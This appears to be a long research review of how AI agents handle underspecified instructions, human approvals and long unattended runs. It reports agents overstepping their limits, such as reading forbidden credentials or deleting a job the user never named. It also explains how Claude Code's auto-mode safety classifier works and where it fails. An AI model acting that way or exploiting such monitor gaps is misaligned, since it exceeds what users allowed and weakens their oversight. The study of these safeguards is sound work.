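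The researchers scored every run against the complete version. A run counts as completed if it produces the right result by following the required steps, as compliant if it breaks none of the original rules, and as a success if it is both.

| Version | Completed | Compliant | Successful | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
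| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

On average, goal gaps cut completion by 57.2 points. Context gaps cut it by 51.3 points and also added about 66,600 tokens per run, probably because agents searched through the wrong sources. GLM-5.3 in Codex, for example, consulted a distracting source in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context, compared with 1.2% of runs with complete instructions.

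Constraint gaps lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. Someone who checked only the finished work would hardly notice the difference.

The completion figures for goal gaps understate how well the agents behaved, because nobody answered their questions. An agent that sensibly stopped to ask what to do counted as not completing the task. Of 141 runs of GLM-5.3 in Codex with the goal missing, 112 broke no rules but didn't finish. The agent asked a question in 55 of those 112 runs and didn't in the other 57.

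### Rules that nobody stated

It seems unfair to score an agent against rules it never received. The scheduling task with its constraint missing is even harsher, because the user also invites the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful" before finishing, and an agent that opens the forbidden packet is following that suggestion.

The success rate of zero across all 20 combinations of model and harness is therefore weak evidence about the agents' judgment. It is better evidence that an unstated rule can harm the user, because the agent has read the credentials whether or not it is to blame.

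The ambiguous version is a fairer test because part of the prohibition remains, but the agent can't be sure the packet contains secrets without opening it. A careful agent might still reason that it doesn't need a validation packet to find three meeting slots.

The researchers also turned off Codex's approval requests and its sandbox, which restricts what commands can do, so neither safeguard could prevent a violation. A user who keeps them on may see fewer violations than the compliance figures indicate.

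### What answers would recover

To estimate how much answers would help, the researchers combined results they already had. For each underspecified run, let C be 1 if the agent asked for information or permission and 0 if it didn't, and let J be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let F be the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimated result is

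(1 − C) · J + C · F.

If the agent asks no question, the run keeps its result. If the agent asks and then fails, but the same agent solved the complete version of the task in two of three runs, the failed run counts as two thirds of a success.

| Version | Runs with a question | Estimated gain in success |
|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
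| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 9.6 points |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 3.1 points |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 3.2 points |

Answers would leave most constraint violations in place, but only because agents rarely asked. When an agent did ask about a task with its constraint missing, the estimated success rate rose from zero to 64.8%. Those runs made up 4.9% of the total, which gives the 3.2 points in the table (4.9% of 64.8).

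An agent can see when a request is missing its goal, but a request that leaves out a prohibition looks normal. The agent therefore has no more reason to ask about the prohibition than the laboratory agent had to ask about zeroing the balance.

The estimate tends to overstate how much questions help. It assumes that any question, however poor, recovers everything that was missing, and it doesn't account for rules the agent had already broken by the time it asked.

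How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness. They asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three. But the effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). A developer who wants an agent to ask more therefore has to test each model in each harness.

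These differences can also change which harness looks best. Codex had a higher success rate than NullClaw on the underspecified versions, 22.2% against 19.9%. With answers, NullClaw has the higher estimated rate, 36.0% against 29.6%. A benchmark that leaves questions unanswered may therefore favour the wrong harness for a user who is available to answer them.

### Answers that arrive early or late

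*AM-Bench* doesn't measure whether the timing of an answer matters. The best evidence on timing uses tasks from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Pu and colleagues had a language model pick out pieces of information in the instructions of three existing benchmarks and delete one or two of them. In one task, the agent has to calculate employees' earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The shortened version names both files and the output columns but omits the calculation. Pu and colleagues ran agents on each version to see how much the deletion hurt performance, and kept 285 versions. They use four categories of information because they separate inputs (which file or database) from context (background knowledge, such as what a company means by a "qualified lead").

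Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 of these versions and controlled when the answer arrived. They first measured the average number of actions each model needed with complete instructions. Then they ran the shortened version and inserted a message from the user at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. A typical message was "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents had no tool for asking, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed the gap.

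The table shows the share of cases solved in at least one of three runs, where a case is one task with one model. MCP-Atlas has short tasks with many different tools, and SWE-Bench Pro has coding tasks.

| Tasks and gap | Complete instructions | Answer at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
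| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal helped almost as much as complete instructions if it came at once, but much less by 30% of the way through the task. In one task, the agent had to export data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and without further guidance the models chose JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. When the answer came at 10%, they wrote a CSV file from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

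Answers about inputs lost their value more gradually, perhaps because agents can find some inputs themselves. When an instruction did not name the database table that held the customer records, agents listed the tables and found the right one by trial and error.

The coding results contradict one of the stronger claims in the paper's abstract, that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. Even at 90%, answers in coding tasks added 12 to 25 points. On MCP-Atlas, a very late answer about the goal made almost no difference, and the eight-point loss for inputs is about two cases out of 28. The steep early drop for goals also involves few cases, from 14 of 18 solved to nine.

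Coding probably tolerates late answers better because an agent can go back and edit what it wrote. The design also makes the coding results vary somewhat less with timing. A few of the coding tasks took only one action when the agent had complete instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same point.

On the third benchmark, a simulated company called TheAgentCompany, timing had no clear effect. Even with complete instructions, agents solved at most 29% of the tasks in any category, so an answer could help only a little.

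### How often agents ask unprompted

Gulati and colleagues then gave three models a tool for asking questions and ran each 100 times on tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The questions were not entirely unprompted, because the researchers had warned the models in the prompt that information might be missing and told them to use the tool to get it.

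Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. However, their best time to ask about goals comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, and they observed the models' questions on the one benchmark where timing made no measurable difference. Pu and colleagues also had a language model look for faults in agents' questions. It found problems of timing or strategy in at most 4% of the runs with questions, and problems with the questions themselves, most often several questions combined into one, in 45% to 97%, depending on the model.

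The asking rates, like those in *AM-Bench*, are not fixed. Pu and colleagues used the same warning in the prompt and tasks from the same simulated company, and found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The selection of tasks and the harness may explain the difference.

Describing the user differently in the prompt can also change how often an agent asks questions. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when its prompt described a user waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. The questions raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. With the executive, the agent gained more per question but completed less of the work.

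### Questions worth asking

A well-timed question helps only if the user knows the answer and the answer is useful. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both conditions with bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-5 rewrite the reports to leave out one to three kinds of information, then ran an agent on 700 of the rewritten reports. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7% with the rewritten ones.

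They then estimated how strongly each kind of information was associated with success, accounting for which other kinds were present. Details of the error, such as the message or the place where the program crashed, had the strongest association (0.183), followed by guidance on how to write the fix (0.098) and a description of the correct behaviour (0.057). The margins of error overlap, so this order is only suggestive, but it makes sense for debugging because an error message often points to the file that needs changing.

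Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the information people most often leave out isn't the information that matters most, but their figures are inconsistent. In a table, error details are missing from 65% of poorly specified reports and the expected behaviour from 33%, while the text reverses these figures. If the table is right, people most often omit error details, which are what the agent most needs.

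The researchers counted a question as answerable by the user if the answer appeared in the full report. Only about 37% of GPT-5's questions met this test. Those questions tended to ask for something the user could see or copy, such as the Python version or the text of an error. The others often asked about the program's internals ("What is the middleware execution order?") or for a judgment ("What is the optimal version?"). The test is imperfect because a user may know things they didn't write in the report.

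The researchers used these findings to train a small model, CLARITI, which asks its questions before a separate agent starts work. On 250 reports, the results were:

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three tasks, so its main advantage is that it needed two fewer questions. Of its questions, 26.4% were about error details, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

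When the researchers trained a version without the reward for answerable questions, it solved only 24.4% of tasks, barely more than with no questions at all. They take this as proof that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its prompt. That may be part of the explanation, but GPT-5 nano's questions were just as hard to answer and still raised the success rate by seven points.

### When to ask

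CLARITI recovered 14.4 of the 19.2 points lost to missing information, and did so before anyone had opened the code. In HiL-Bench, an agent that couldn't look at the database found few of the blockers. The two results measure different things, but much of the contrast is probably due to the kind of information missing. Bug reports tend to lack the same few things, so a model can learn to ask for them without looking at the project. HiL-Bench's gaps often depend on the particular database.

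An agent should therefore ask about the goal, and about facts that a type of task always needs, before it plans. Answers about the goal are also the most likely to lose their value if they come late. Writing a plan may itself prompt such questions. Pu and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on TheAgentCompany with several styles of prompt, and it asked questions in 80% of runs when it planned first, compared with 69% under ReAct. But many of the extra questions were unnecessary. On tasks where agents could reliably work out the missing information, the planning agent asked in 88% of runs and the ReAct agent in 61%. Questions also raised the planning agent's overall success rate by less, 6.0 points compared with 10.1 for the ReAct agent.

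Questions about inputs can usually wait until the agent has explored its environment, since it may find the answer itself or at least learn what to ask. The system in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* works this way in simulated customer service. After each tool call, a separate model checks the result for gaps that only the user can fill. With an untrained model in this role, the system asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent did slightly worse than with no help. After the model was trained, the system asked 1.3 questions per task and success rose from 15.4% to 17.8%.

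An agent can also check its uncertainty just before it acts. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the model report at every step how confident it is in its next action and, separately, how uncertain it is about what the user wants. A single confidence score mixes these up. An agent shopping for a shirt may hesitate because the shop has many similar ones, and should then keep looking, or because the user never gave a size, and should then ask. If uncertainty about the request reaches a set threshold, the harness replaces the planned action with a question. On household tasks, half of them underspecified, this method scored 73% higher than a ReAct agent that reported one number, on a combined measure of asking when necessary and not asking otherwise.

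A check like this depends on the model being uncertain, so it won't catch a rule that the agent has no reason to expect. *AM-Bench* recommends that users state permissions before anything else, and that a harness not treat an action as permitted merely because the agent can carry it out. But users can forget to state a rule. Reading the agent's plan may remind them, though agents often depart from their plans. A more dependable safeguard is for the harness to stop before any action that opens private data, sends something or can't be undone, and to ask the user even when the agent has no question.

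## Claude Code in daily use: approvals, interruptions and questions

A harness that asks for approval before every risky action protects users only if they read the requests. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked by default before it ran most commands or edited files. Anthropic's usage data show how people responded to these requests, how often they interrupted the agent, and why it stopped to consult them. The data come from ordinary work, where no experimenter had removed anything from the instructions.

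### Turns and interruptions

For its February study, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn to over 45 minutes in early January. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. These figures measure elapsed time, unlike METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task would take a person.

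Data from outside the company look similar. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs, most of them using Claude Code. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

Users turned on full automatic approval more often as they gained experience, from about 20% of sessions among those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupted the agent more often, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong.

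That may be right, but the figures don't prove it. If experienced users' turns contain more actions, each turn gives them more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a prompt from a novice at the task typically set off about five actions, and a prompt from an expert about 12. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differed by that much, interrupting 5% and 9% of turns would mean 1 interruption per 100 actions for new users and 0.75 for experienced ones. This is only an illustration, because expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but it shows that interruptions per turn can rise while interruptions per action fall.

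The experienced group are also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. They may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

### Why Claude stops and why people step in

Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions and group the reasons. These were the most common:

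| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
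| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many interruptions aren't corrections. At least 14% came from people who either had what they needed or wanted to do the next part by hand. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they supplied missing context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

Only 13% of Claude's stops were for requests that it found vague or incomplete. In the largest group, Claude offered the user a choice of approaches, but the agent may still have most of the influence over important decisions it leaves to the user. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work through a dataset with a coding agent, which Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) identifies as Claude Code. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible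 options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were defensible, but this suggests that people may add little judgment of their own even when a stop counts as human involvement.

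The two sets of records differ on how often Claude asks questions. In Anthropic's data, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in 4.5%. They call the difference from Anthropic's results surprising and don't explain it. The developers who share their logs may work differently from most users. Anthropic also counts requests for passwords and test results among Claude's stops, and a narrower definition of a question would give a lower rate.

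Neither study can show whether Claude asked its questions at the right moment, since the records usually don't reveal whether it should have asked earlier or could have found the answer itself. Interruptions offer some evidence, because when a user breaks in to supply missing context, Claude might have done better to ask for it.

Most corrections come after the agent has finished. In SWE-chat, users pushed back on about 46% of turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. They did this about ten times as often as they cut a turn short. A language model classified the turns, so the exact share is uncertain, but counting only interruptions clearly misses most corrections.

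Users can push back only on errors they notice. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the code before and after each commit (a saved set of changes). When the agent had written more than 99% of the committed code, the commits introduced 0.47 apparent vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. Users pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session. A scanner can raise false alarms, and the projects may have differed, but users apparently missed many of the extra flaws even though they were correcting the agent in nearly half of turns.

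### Reviewing a plan and reviewing a step

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent explores the project without editing it and then presents a plan for approval. This is global planning, but because the agent explores first, it can discover ambiguities, such as the seven similar columns in HiL-Bench, before it commits to anything.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of prompts to approve a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

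One likely reason is that a plan covers the decisions people want to make. In the study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Permission prompts are usually about execution decisions, which people have mostly left to the agent.

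Developers' own accounts fit this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid research platform. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent has done any work, whereas a single command often looks reasonable even when the agent has misunderstood the task. Fewer developers gave agents a lot of autonomy in planning (34%) than in any of the other 10 activities in the survey.

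But the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully. A plan combines many steps, and a user who objects to one of them may reject the whole thing. If a plan has 16 steps and the user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the chance of a rejection is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39,

which is the rate that Anthropic reports. Real plans vary in length, and objections aren't independent, so the match is a coincidence. Still, some of the gap would exist even if people gave every step the same attention. Most single commands are also routine and deserve approval. And people who ask for a plan may be more careful than average, or may be working on something harder.

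Users may also reject a plan that has nothing wrong with it. Reading it may make them realise they care about something they hadn't mentioned, like the shoppers who realised they had a favourite brand of toothpaste. They may want a smaller change or a different approach that is equally good, or they may have decided to do the job themselves. They lose little by rejecting a plan, because the agent hasn't changed any code yet.

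One task can also produce several rejections. If each draft had an independent 39% chance of rejection, about 85% of tasks would have an approved plan by the second draft. The 39% is therefore best understood as a sign that people often use plans to change what the agent will do. Anthropic does not break down the reasons for rejection, so readers cannot estimate how many of the plans contained errors.

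Approval doesn't prove that a plan was right, especially if people defer to an agent's recommendations as readily as the analysts did. A plan also can't show everything that will happen. For example, "Remove the old branches" may be a sensible step, but the command that carries it out may still delete a colleague's work. Reviewing the plan is a good way to catch a misunderstood goal, but harmful commands need a separate check.

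### Approval fatigue

Permission prompts are supposed to let users stop an action before Claude Code takes it. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August it reported 97%. By June, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

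A high approval rate could simply mean that nearly all the commands were safe. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ever ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic then had an automatic check judge the same commands. Its published totals give this breakdown:

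| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the check caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with repeated prompts wearing down attention. However, the people who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The study environment also put none of the testers' own files at risk, so developers may be more careful on their own projects. Even so, a 13.6% catch rate is very low for commands that Anthropic chose to be obviously dangerous.

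Developers who are careful in other ways don't seem to be much more careful about approvals. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, which is not a reliable difference. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

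### How the automatic check decides

The check in the testers' study is the core of Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version released in March. The harness lets Claude read files, search, and edit code inside the project without review. A second model, the classifier, judges everything else in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it reconsiders the action with longer reasoning. The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't.

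When an action is blocked, Claude receives the reason and either looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user, so a block doesn't always interrupt anyone. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval.

Several of the actions the check is designed to stop are guesses at what a vague instruction means. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without asking. The check blocks this because the user never identified that job, which might belong to someone else.

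When Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up" a set of proposed changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite their history. The manager's instruction to "invite everyone" could cause the same error, since the manager did ask for invitations.

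The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff's daily work. Anthropic acknowledges that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who does review every action carefully. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Auto mode also did better in a sample of real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these figures rely on a model's grading of harm. Users also chose their own modes, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

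### Automatic approval becomes the default

Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on those plans the following week. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists it as the built-in starting mode for Claude Code in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, on every plan. Users can still choose manual approval.

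The change removes most permission requests but not Claude's questions. According to the documentation, no mode answers those automatically, not even the one that skips permission checks. Someone who never sees a permission prompt may still have to tell the agent which of two approaches to take.

Cursor, a rival coding tool, has made a similar switch. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a classifier that reviews the agent's actions and is now the default for new users. It can open files before classifying an action, because the safety of running a script depends on its contents. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. At some of Cursor's business customers, about 40% of actions had previously been blocked.

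Anthropic's closest figure comes from one customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block. This isn't the same measure, because after a block the agent often tries another route without interrupting the user. Cursor's and Anthropic's figures both suggest that most sessions now run without the check stopping anything. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions Cursor's check misses, so a low interruption rate alone doesn't show that the check works well.

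The new defaults also make it harder to compare usage over time. A session with full automatic approval in February meant that someone had turned off the manual prompts, but since August it may mean that a new user kept the default settings. Approvals per session will fall for the same reason, even if the model is no more reliable and users trust it no more.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while their success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The fall in interventions is difficult to interpret for related reasons. Anthropic takes the two trends as evidence that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It argues that the smooth growth of the longest turns also supports this, because growth driven by better models alone should have jumped with each release.

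But the fall in interventions is an average over all sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, so the two figures don't show that the hardest tasks needed less help. Over those months, staff also had time to learn what to delegate and how to phrase their requests, and Anthropic was improving its models and the harness. To separate these causes, Anthropic would have to give comparable users the same tasks and vary only the model or only the starting mode.

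## Long unattended runs: how far agents get before a person is needed

Tests that leave agents alone can show how far they get without help, which usage data can't show once someone has stepped in. As a rough guide to the results, if an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time.

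Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find the longest task that an agent can complete with success rate s:

H = ln s / ln p.

The task length H at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time is 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable and 693 steps if each is 99.9% reliable. These two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second can handle tasks ten times as long.

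The formula assumes that agents never recover from mistakes. If an agent with 99% reliability instead notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. Coding agents can often recover by running tests, but laboratory agents have fewer chances to. Chen and colleagues point out that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside evidence.

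A person can also handle recovery. Suppose the 99% agent can't repair anything itself, and someone inspects the finished 100-step task and sends the agent back to the start if anything is wrong. The agent will take 273 steps on average, and the person will make 2.7 inspections. If the person inspects every 20 steps and sends the agent back only to the last inspection, the averages are 122 steps and 6.1 inspections. More frequent checks save the agent work but take more of the person's time. Both calculations assume the person catches every mistake, but the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands.

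### Carrying out a plan that someone else wrote

Agents often depart from their own plans, so it can be hard to tell whether a long task failed because of the plan or its execution. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by giving the model the plan and all the knowledge it needs to carry it out. The knowledge is in the prompt, as a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. The model then receives the plan one word per turn, and each time it looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total. If "table" is worth 34 and "river" is worth −12, a model that receives them in that order should answer 34 and then 22.

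The researchers first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. That is an average reliability of about 95% per turn, so the model must have become less reliable after the first turn.

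One possible reason is that the prompt gets longer. Another is that the model's own mistakes accumulate in it. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect, so length alone had little effect on them. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and another wrong answer becomes more likely after a string of them.

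Self-conditioning affects a model only after its first mistake, because until then the record contains no errors. The simple formula is too pessimistic about agents that repair their mistakes, but an agent that conditions on its mistakes may make more.

When a person sends an agent a message pointing out a mistake, the mistake stays in the prompt. In the ReAct experiment, the person instead deleted the false sentence. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning, whereas telling a model to check its answers didn't fully eliminate it. It may be better to restart an agent from a corrected state than to point out its mistake in the same session. But removing the history is easy in their test, where only the running total matters, and riskier in a task where the agent needs to remember what it has tried.

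With reasoning switched on, however, Qwen3 models were about as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its tendency to continue a pattern. The prompt also left out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned afresh on each turn, without referring to its previous answers.

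Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could complete at most six additions with at least 80% accuracy. Among models that used reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could complete 120 by the same standard, Claude Sonnet 4 could complete 432 and GPT-5 could complete 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5's result is equivalent to about one uncorrected mistake per 10,000 steps.

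These are all 2025 models. A well-designed agent would do the sums in code, and the test allows only one correct way to carry out the plan, whereas a real agent can depart from its plan and still succeed. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, including ALFWorld and WebShop. Their results show that a correct plan isn't enough for a long unattended run, and that how a model handles its own errors matters as well as how often it makes them.

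### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The best-known measure of how far agents get alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They found horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. If the simple formula held, an agent's error rate would have to halve every 3.6 months to keep up that pace.

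The 27 hours refer to human work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ).

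H is the 50% time horizon, because P is one half when t equals H. The constant b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, so a task that takes a person 27 hours may take an agent only a few hours.

A 50% chance of success is too low for most people who want to leave an agent alone. If agents failed at a constant rate, the chance of success would halve with every additional 27 hours of human work, and the time horizon for a success rate s would be 27 × ln s / ln 0.5 hours. That is 8.7 hours at 80% and about 23 minutes at 99%.

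METR's own 80% horizons are shorter than a constant rate predicts. A forum user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which allow a comparison:

| Success rate | GPT-5, METR's figures | GPT-5, constant failure rate | 27-hour model, constant failure rate | 27-hour model, with GPT-5's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours | 27 hours |
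| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 99% | Not published | 2 minutes | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

The last column assumes that success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, which may not be true of newer models.

A constant failure rate doesn't fit because agents' failures depend partly on the task, not just on luck. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, GPT-5 would have failed all six of six runs on fewer than 2% of tasks. Running the agent again can help with the mixed group, but the tasks it always fails need a person or a better model.

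METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks taking two minutes. Within that range, how long a task takes people barely predicts whether an agent will fail, which is another reason not to treat the 6 or 23 minutes in the bottom row of the table as a reliable limit for unsupervised work.

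The growth rate is also better established than the horizons themselves. Only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) adopted in January take a person eight hours or more, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with them. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats METR's analysis with different treatments of uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

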